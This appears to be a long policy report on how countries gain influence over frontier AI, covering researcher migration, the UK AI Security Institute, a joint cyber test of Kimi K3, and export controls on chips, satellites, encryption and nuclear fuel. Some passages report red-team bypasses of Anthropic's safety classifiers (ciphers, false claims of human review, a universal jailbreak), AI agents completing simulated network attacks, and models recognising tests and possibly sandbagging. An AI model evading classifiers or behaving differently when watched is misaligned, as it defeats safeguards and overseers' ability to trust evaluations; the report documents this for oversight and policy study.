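If the European Commission asked developers for loss figures, it would need staff who could tell whether the figures were sound. Few people can do this, and most of them work for developers. Some people argue that a country gains influence because leading researchers live there, others that a government gains it by employing people who understand frontier models. These claims need separate answers. In Britain, for example, one of the world's best AI laboratories is in London but belongs to Google, while the government employs a much smaller team of its own to test models.

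### Where AI researchers train and work

China educates more top AI researchers than any other country, but more top researchers work in the United States than in China. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% were working in the United States and 28% in China.

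Newer figures cover many more people but leave out China. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people who have contributed to AI research papers, datasets or new models. In 2025 Zeki counted about 220,500 of them in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany, 34,400 in Britain and 31,500 in Canada. Switzerland and Singapore had the most per capita, at about 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. These counts include far more people than frontier developers employ, so they are a poor guide to who could train a frontier model.

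### An 89% fall in what?

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to AI Index data cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. The index's chapter page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, reports that the number fell by 80% in the last year alone.

The 89% drop could be in net flow (arrivals minus departures), which the chapter's chart of movement shows, though the wording suggests a drop in arrivals. Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. In an invented example, 500 researchers arrive each month and 264 leave, a net gain of 236. If arrivals drop to 300 and departures rise to 274, the net gain falls by 89% to 26, while arrivals fall by only 40%. Stanford HAI doesn't print the 2017 value that would settle which quantity the 89% describes.

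It gives a peak net flow for the United States of 324.6 in 2022 and a value of 26.0 for 2025. These are twelve-month rolling averages, and the 2025 values for all countries are multiples of one twelfth, so the unit is probably people per month. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 researchers in 2022 and 312 in 2025, when Britain gained 62, Canada lost 85 and India lost about 200.

The latest drop may be overstated because Zeki relies on public career profiles. Stanford HAI explains that Zeki assumes people still live at their last known location until they update their profiles, so someone who moved in 2025 and hasn't done so counts as having stayed. Arrivals and departures have also declined across countries, which suggests that more researchers are staying where they are. The United States is attracting fewer people, but no other country is gaining them in similar numbers.

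### Visas and recruitment schemes

In September 2025 President Trump began requiring employers to pay $100,000 for each new application for an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, when the worker is outside the country. Foreign students already at American universities can usually switch to the visa without their employer having to pay this. Since spring 2026, the lottery for these visas has favoured better-paid applicants.

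The payment hurts universities and start-ups more than frontier developers, which already spend far more than $100,000 on a researcher. The new lottery rules also disadvantage start-ups that pay less, but universities are exempt from the lottery. Both changes came too late to explain most of the decline from the 2022 peak in Zeki's data, which ends in 2025.

Other governments have tried to attract researchers who might otherwise go to the United States or stay there. Most of their schemes cover science in general.

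| Jurisdiction | Scheme | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Global Talent Fund (2025) | £54 million for 60–80 researchers, including members of their teams |
| Canada | Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative (2025) | Up to C$1.7 billion for more than 1,000 researchers |
| European Union | Choose Europe (2025) | €500 million over three years, with larger grants for people who relocate |
| China | K visa (2025) | Entry for young science and technology graduates without a job offer |

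Governments can compete for academics, but not for the researchers frontier developers want most. The British fund works out at between £675,000 and £900,000 per person over five years. In the summer it opened, Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million each, which is more than the whole fund.

There are few measured results from efforts to attract talent from abroad, and most are counts of applications. In 2023 Canada offered 10,000 work permits to holders of American H-1B visas and received enough applications to fill them all within two days. By 2025, however, more AI researchers were leaving Canada than moving there. Across all sciences, applications from the United States for the EU's European Research Council grants for senior researchers rose from about two dozen to more than a hundred in the 2025 round.

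Researchers have studied China's older recruitment schemes most carefully. In 2023 Dongbo Shi and colleagues reported in *Science* that the Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruited scientists working abroad, attracted strong researchers, but that the very best candidates were more likely to decline. Those who accepted went on to publish more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more research funding and larger teams. But recruitment may matter less to Chinese developers than education within China. The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, found that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

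### Google DeepMind in London

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. British ministers did not intervene. The law that now lets them block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds dates from 2021.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, hoping to keep some independence. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its laboratory in California. In 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Some London staff objected and reportedly sought to join a union, but Google did not restore the pledge. Since DeepMind's own scientists could not hold Google to that policy, their presence in Britain is unlikely to enable the British government to do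 so.

Google needs these researchers and could not replace them quickly, so they have leverage over the company. The British government lacks that leverage because it can't order them to stop work. It can regulate what they do in London, much as California regulates work done in California, though Google could move sensitive projects to its American offices. Britain has few such laws so far. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a voluntary safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information.

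The US government may have more power over DeepMind's access to its own work than Britain does. When the June directive barred foreigners from Anthropic's two models, the company's foreign employees lost access too. A similar order to Google would lock British researchers in London out of models they helped build.

Resident researchers still benefit Britain, partly through what they do after leaving their employers. Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind in Paris before he co-founded Mistral, and a country with many such people has a better chance of producing its own companies. Employment law affects how soon they can move. Google DeepMind has reportedly used non-compete clauses that keep some departing British staff from joining a rival for up to a year. California refuses to enforce such clauses, and Britain could do the same without Google's consent.

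Some researchers also go into government. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. DeepMind's presence in London probably gives the British government more influence through the experts it supplies than through any power over Google.

### What the AI Security Institute does

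Britain began building its testing team in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI. The taskforce became an institute that November. The AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and is distributing over £15 million in research grants. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, far below what frontier developers pay, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top specialists.

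The institute gets models before release through separate arrangements with each developer. Leading companies accepted the principle of pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI later included security research in their non-binding memoranda with Britain. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested OpenAI's o1 the following month.

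British testers measure whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether its safeguards prevent this. They also study how well people can oversee AI agents and whether models behave as intended. In one type of test, they put an agent inside a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on one such attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

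Low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, because it may do better with more computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A government that wants to test models itself therefore needs a large computing budget as well as skilled staff.

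### What developers have changed because of it

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's work with companies "strengthens safeguards in real systems". OpenAI and Anthropic published more detailed accounts of this work in September 2025.

The British team sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers. The American testers found a way to take control of an agent's session and impersonate its user, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

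Anthropic gave both governments' testers access to the classifiers protecting its Claude models, including early versions. The testers got past the classifiers by hiding harmful requests in ciphers or by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the conversation. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response.

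These are companies' descriptions of their own good behaviour, but they are specific and include the unflattering admission that outsiders defeated a safeguard. The companies changed classifiers and products, but neither said that the British findings had led it to delay a release or retrain the underlying model. The institute has thus changed how developers protect their models. No supplier of chips or chip-making machines appears to have obtained as much from an American developer.

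### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model developed by Moonshot AI in Beijing. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. The testers published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

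| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the two best |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, which reached only step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI had also tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

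The comparison has limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so ordinary customers would not see the same results. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the testers could run. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route built in for the attacker. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network once somebody gives it initial access, but it shows little about how the model would do against a bank.

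Moonshot later published the parameters anyway, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Users can now remove the model's safeguards by further training, so a later fix by Moonshot would not protect anyone from existing copies. The test may have been more useful in Washington, where the government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. The joint assessment, which Britain helped produce, gave US officials evidence about how dangerous one of the best of these models was, although it's unclear whether the results changed anyone's mind.

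### When the access stops

AISI has influence over developers but little leverage. A company that stopped sharing models with it would lose free expert testing and some credibility, but could turn to CAISI or to American non-profits that do similar work. Like nearly every other evaluation body outside the two host states, AISI also cannot forbid a release.

In September 2026 the institute lost access to new models because the White House asked frontier developers to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access returned after 17 days, a long interruption compared with the time available for testing. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 for about two weeks before its public release in July. If British testers could have started only after such a review, they would have received the model when it was already on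 sale, too late to suggest changes before customers used it.

Developers had apparently received only a request, but the June directive showed that Washington could turn such a request into an order. Even if Britain passed a law requiring companies to share their models, it might still not get them in time, because a company facing conflicting orders would probably obey the government of the country where it is headquartered.

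Tests are also becoming less reliable because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers that it thought they were testing it, and newer models suspect this far more often. This matters most for tests of conduct, although a model could also deliberately do badly on a test of ability.

Researchers can partly counter the problem by suppressing the patterns inside a model that correspond to its awareness of being tested. When Anthropic's own researchers did this to Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose somewhat. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer can refuse to outsiders even when it lets them send prompts. As models get better at recognising tests, the institute will therefore depend more on developers' goodwill.

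### Do developers tell more to a tester that cannot punish them?

A company that shows a regulator a flaw in its model may give it evidence for a fine. Showing AISI the same flaw is much less risky, and the company may get help fixing it. On this argument, AISI learns so much partly because it lacks legal powers.

Aviation offers some evidence that people report mistakes more readily to a body that cannot punish them. In the 1970s American pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The system has since received more than two million reports.

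But American aviation also has a regulator, and pilots report partly because reporting protects them from it. The example supports separating the people who collect information from those who impose penalties, but it doesn't show that a country is better off without penalties. A tester that depends entirely on goodwill also has a reason to avoid harsh public criticism of a company whose next model it wants to see.

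*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. The inspection powers that ministers sought in October could be compatible with its present role if another body used them. The institute would still talk with developers in confidence, and developers would know that refusing to cooperate might lead the other body to inspect them. They might still become more cautious if they expected the two bodies to share information.

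### What smaller countries gain from the network

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. An international network of these bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It later took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

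Smaller members mainly gain methods and tools that would be expensive to develop alone. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several national institutes already use it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national testing capacity and a supply of trained people would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with billions for a programme to train frontier models. A country that shares software and test designs could start with a smaller budget.

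Members can also contribute knowledge that larger institutes lack. In one joint exercise led by Singapore, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A developer in California might not have noticed this, and an institute whose staff speak the language can also check whether the next version is better.

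Each member government still has to negotiate with developers for access to unreleased models. Kenya can use the same software as Britain and test anything available to the public, but it may not see a new frontier model until its citizens do. Even Britain briefly lost its early access in September, and after that it could not guarantee early access to its partners.

China is not a member and is building its own organisation. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Countries in those regions may be able to work with both groups. Those with their own testers would be better able to judge the models that either side offers them.

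## Does strict control cost a jurisdiction its influence?

Britain's AI Security Institute sees unreleased models partly because it makes few demands that would lead a company to refuse. A government with legal powers can demand more but risks losing the work it wants to influence. A strict rule changes more in each project it covers but may cover fewer projects, because firms can move, buyers can choose another supplier and researchers can take other jobs. This trade-off matters most for the United States, which has more to withhold than any other country.

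### Strictness and reach in a simple model

A example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Let *s* be the strictness of a rule, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule the government could write), and let *r* be the share of activity that stays within the government's reach. Influence is *s* × *r*. In the first case, *r* = 1 − 0.6*s*, so the strictest rule drives away only 60% of the activity. In the second, activity leaves more readily, and *r* = 1 − 1.5*s*.

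| Strictness | Influence if activity mostly stays (*r* = 1 − 0.6*s*) | Influence if activity leaves readily (*r* = 1 − 1.5*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 (peak) |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.83 | 0.42 (peak) | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

In general, if *r* = 1 − *ks*, influence peaks at *s* = 1/(2*k*), where it equals 1/(4*k*). If *k* is below 0.5, the peak lies above *s* = 1, so the strictest possible rule (*s* = 1) gives the most influence.

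At both peaks in the table, half the activity has already left, so a falling market share does not prove that a rule is too strict. Still, making a rule too strict is a worse mistake than making it too mild. A government that chooses a strictness of 0.83 when activity leaves readily ends up with no influence, while one that chooses 0.33 when activity mostly stays still gets 0.27 of a possible 0.42. Since governments seldom know *k* in advance, they have reason to start with a milder rule.

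The model leaves out time. Firms and customers take years to move, so *r* stays close to 1 at first, and a very strict rule looks successful in its first year whichever case applies. The model also leaves out other governments. If they copy the rule, a firm gains nothing by leaving and *k* falls.

The model is most misleading when the government wants to stop an activity. A government that bans the sale of bomb-grade uranium does not mind if the trade shrinks, provided buyers cannot get the uranium elsewhere. American chip controls on China partly have this kind of aim, so people can agree on all the facts about them and still disagree about whether they work.

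### Satellites after 1999

In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed into a village near its launch site. Insurers wanted to know the cause before covering more launches, so the satellite's maker, Loral, shared technical information with the Chinese investigators. Its competitor Hughes had done the same after earlier failures. Many in Congress believed these disclosures had helped China improve its missiles. From 1999, a new law treated every commercial communications satellite as a weapon for export purposes and moved licensing from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department.

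The American share of the market then fell, though estimates vary with what people count. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* puts the average share at 83% before the change and 50% by the middle of the next decade. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) examines in detail a study led by the US Air Force's research laboratory that found a decline from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. (ITAR is the State Department's rules for exporting weapons.) Companies in that study blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years, equal to about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its revenue.

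Some buyers left because of the rules. According to The Space Review, Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. Chinese operators stopped buying American satellites. France's Alcatel advertised a satellite free of controlled American parts and doubled its market share to more than 20% between 1998 and 2004. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at Com Dev, a Canadian component supplier, said the company had reduced its "dependence on the U.S. supply chain" because of unacceptable delays.

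Hoffner doubts that the rules explain most of the decline. The technology bubble burst in the same years and bankrupted several American satellite operators. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, so many of the satellites counted in the supposedly freer years of 1996–98 had been ordered under the old strict rules. The hardest fact for the critics to explain is that the American share reached 69% in 2013, before the government relaxed the controls. By then Alcatel's successor had abandoned its line of supposedly unrestricted satellites, after American investigators found that the best-selling one contained American parts from suppliers who had not obtained licences.

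The rules probably cost American companies some sales, but they didn't destroy the industry. They may still not have been worth the cost. Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, judged the security benefits too small to justify it, and traced the law to fights over China policy, departmental authority and the Clinton presidency. In 2014 the government returned export control of most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department but kept the ban on sales to China, apparently having concluded that it could stay strict with China without being as strict with Canada.

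The comparison with AI is strongest for friendly customers, who in both cases faced rules written with an adversary in mind. It is weaker for substitutes, because two European companies already built comparable satellites in 1999, whereas no company outside the United States and China has a comparable AI model. But a customer who finds an alternative model can switch within days, while a satellite takes two or three years to build.

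### Encryption in the 1990s

Foreign buyers could replace American encryption far more cheaply. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and until 2000 it limited the strength of what companies could sell abroad. Exported products generally had 40-bit keys, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. Trying every 40-bit key takes about 1.1 trillion attempts, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers to decrypt a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key, which took eight days. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit code in three and a half hours.

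The mathematics behind encryption was public, so programmers outside the United States could write strong products themselves despite US export controls. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. Most US allies had looser limits, and a federal appeals panel ruled that year that the US controls violated free speech. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

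People disputed the cost, as they did with satellites. An industry group forecast losses of tens of billions of dollars by 2000, while the National Research Council, which advises the government, found evidence only for a minimum loss of a few hundred million a year. American companies kept their lead in browsers and operating systems throughout, so the higher forecast looks badly wrong, although the government relaxed its controls before foreign buyers had fully adjusted.

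Because of US export limits on encryption, many foreigners probably spent several years using codes that American intelligence agencies could break. The limits also made many ordinary Americans less secure, because they downloaded the weak export version, which was easier to get. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-strength keys, which attackers could use to break into connections that should have been secure.

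The closest parallel in AI is the open-weight model. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing such models, foreigners could still download Kimi K3 or its successors from China. Training a frontier model is different because it takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, whereas a good programmer with a textbook could write strong encryption in the 1990s. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive versions of the same American AI systems with different abilities. The weaker versions may resemble the 40-bit browser, and buyers may accept them as long as no competitor offers a stronger one.

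### Nuclear fuel and safeguards

The United States sold nuclear technology partly to influence what buyers did with it, so this case is closer to AI policy than the other two. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a country that wanted American fuel or reactors had to sign an agreement promising peaceful use. Inspections, known as safeguards, checked that it kept the promise. In the 1960s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-communist countries could buy, and its companies won most reactor exports.

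The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the United States' share of world nuclear fuel exports fell from 29% to 10% between 1994 and 2008, and its share of reactor and equipment exports fell from 11% to 7%. Russia now has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity.

Unreliable supply seems to have damaged America's position as a nuclear supplier at least as much as strict conditions did. Its decline began before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which critics blame. The Act required most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors and required the government to renegotiate existing agreements. But Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to build their own enrichment plants in 1970, and the Soviet Union soon began selling enrichment to the West. In 1974 the American government stopped taking new fuel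 orders because it had promised all its capacity, so customers could no longer assume that American fuel would always be available. American utilities then almost stopped ordering reactors, which deprived manufacturers of their home market.

The safeguards outlasted the United States' market share because other suppliers adopted them. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 its members agreed to require inspection of all nuclear sites in nearly every buyer country. France replaced the United States as fuel supplier to India's Tarapur power station in 1982, but the inspections there continued. American technology in other countries' products also helped keep the safeguards in place. The United Arab Emirates bought South Korean reactors in 2009, but the design relied on American technology, so the UAE still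 needed an agreement with Washington, in which it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

A hosted AI model resembles reactor fuel because the customer needs continuing supply and the supplier can keep attaching conditions. The AI customer is more vulnerable to a cutoff, since a reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel and its owner can store another. The United States is also more vulnerable to competition, because AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A foreign ministry that rejects an American condition can use a Chinese model without meeting that condition.

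### The case for selling American AI abroad

Current US policy tries to sell technology widely and deny it selectively. The argument for selling is that countries come to depend on the technology they build on. Chicago Policy Review describes how American software, cloud services and chips spread American standards, tied foreign economies to American infrastructure and earned money to develop the next generation of products. In the model's terms, a mild rule with very wide reach gave the United States more power than a strict one would have.

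The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, puts this argument into practice. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. It had received 78 applications when it closed the first round, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The programme is meant to extend American leadership and, in the words of the agency's notice, to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

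On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. By then it had renamed the programme after "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". Packages that buyers choose get faster export reviews, diplomatic support and priority referrals for federal finance. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals, without offering a full stack.

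These figures cover sellers, but the programme can increase American influence only through buyers. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could become a way to approve deals that would have happened anyway. Salesforce, one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Better evidence would be a government that had been about to buy a Chinese system but chose an American one because of the financing. No such sale seems to be public yet.

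### Four years of chip controls on China

The argument for denying China advanced chips is that selling them to make China dependent gives it what it needs to end that dependence. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that China's lack of advanced chips is the main thing preventing it from overtaking the United States in AI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which quotes Pottinger, adds that Chinese law and policy encourage commercial laboratories to share what they develop with the military.

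Washington has alternated between the two approaches. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by designing slightly slower ones. A year later the government restricted those too. It also began requiring a licence for sales to companies anywhere in the world that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in a country under an American arms embargo, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains. In January 2025 the outgoing administration extended licensing to much of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule. Its successor announced in May that it would not enforce the new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*.

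The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The next month, a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licences, including a requirement that an independent laboratory check every shipment.

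*Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) reports that officials later approved 579,868 H200 chips for Chinese companies, two of which the Pentagon had linked to the military. Far fewer seem to have arrived. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or about one in seven of those approved.

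Chinese companies also obtained restricted chips without a licence. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At two kilowatts per chip, this would be about 750,000 chips, more than the government approved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling does happen, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

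Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia chips could also legally rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this gap. On 16 November, the same day it named the 33 export groups, the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to close it. The rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, an idea that lawyers had disputed when the department applied it to Anthropic's models in June. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that advanced chips now also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider the risk of diversion there unusually high. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, and its state funds own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

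### What the controls have achieved

The controls have helped preserve a very large gap in computing power between the United States and China. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%. These figures are so close to Epoch AI's older estimates that they may come from the same data. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, and the gap would be considerably wider without smuggling.

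The gap between models is much narrower, with Chinese models trailing American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers use chips efficiently, and some have trained their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. This technique, called distillation, requires access to a model but relatively few chips, so chip controls cannot prevent it.

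Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese chips can replace American ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Chinese factories still lack EUV lithography machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips. Demand for Chinese chips has grown faster than production capacity, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip and told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

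China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the export controls did not create its wish for independence, just as American satellite rules did not create Europe's space industry. But the controls did give Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy inferior local chips, and a threat to cut off supplies works only on a country that still depends on them. CNAS's 2023 article *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* warned that a broad ban would damage American firms' dominance of the market and so weaken an important lever for governing AI.

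Consistently denying China chips and consistently selling them are both coherent policies, but alternating between the two is harder to defend, because China gets some of the chips and also a strong reason to replace them. Lawfare argues that loose periods let China stockpile equipment legally, while constant changes make it hard for American companies to plan. Cold War controls, by contrast, were broad and stable, partly because the leading technology companies had little power to oppose them and depended on government money in a way that Nvidia doesn't.

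Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a repost of an expert comment, argues that chip controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. That is probably an overstatement, because Chinese developers, though only seven months behind, would almost certainly have done better with seven times the compute. The controls appear to have delayed them. But the controls were not designed to give Washington a say in how Chinese developers test their models, and they have not visibly done so.

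### Did the June cut-off damage American influence?

The order that made Anthropic switch off two models for 18 days denied access to allies as well as adversaries. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order wrecked the administration's own export strategy. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies, and he expects similar distrust now. Before June, Leicht had called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" in *Import Imperatives*, arguing that it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' economic viability for a long time.

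The Snowden affair is a useful guide because it happened more than a decade ago, so its long-term effects are now visible. Some customers left American companies. Germany's government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014, and Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's, reportedly in part because of the spying. European courts twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, which burdened American companies for years. But most European customers complained and kept buying. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud industry, found that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

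Allies behaved much the same way after June 2026. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while Fable 5 was still off the market. Just after the restrictions ended, EU spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks about Mythos and that in the meantime it had access to another American model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. ENISA later tested Mythos 5, and in November Japan and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration.

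Investors didn't abandon Anthropic either, as its record share offering in November showed. Its revenue also kept growing, though the company could still have lost some foreign customers. Anton Leicht warned of a full and lasting cut-off, so a short one that covered only two models doesn't refute his warning.

Some governments also appear to be hedging. In October, Britain sought legal powers over foreign AI companies. Just Security describes India as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology as Washington moves away from a rules-based export system. An executive at Cohere, the Canadian developer, told Axios that governments intend to work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't", which would benefit Cohere. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, but many began before June, so the total is weak evidence of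 the order's effect.

The clearest change so far is in what partners ask for. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The order therefore seems to have slightly increased what the United States must offer partners to keep its influence, without much reducing how far that influence extends.

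Six months is too short to settle the question, though. Countries that could not replace American models by December would have kept using them even if they planned to stop. The three European governments that agreed to enrich their own uranium in 1970 still relied on American fuel for years afterwards, so sales in 1971 would have shown no problem. Long contracts with non-American suppliers of computing power or models would be an earlier warning than a fall in American sales.

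### When a strict rule keeps its influence

Strict rules have lasted best where the people they affect could not easily leave, could not find a close substitute, and faced the same rule in allied countries.

| Controlled item | Exit and substitutes | Did allies have the same rule? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites after 1999 | European makers, though some used American parts | No | Some lost sales; the ban on China survived |
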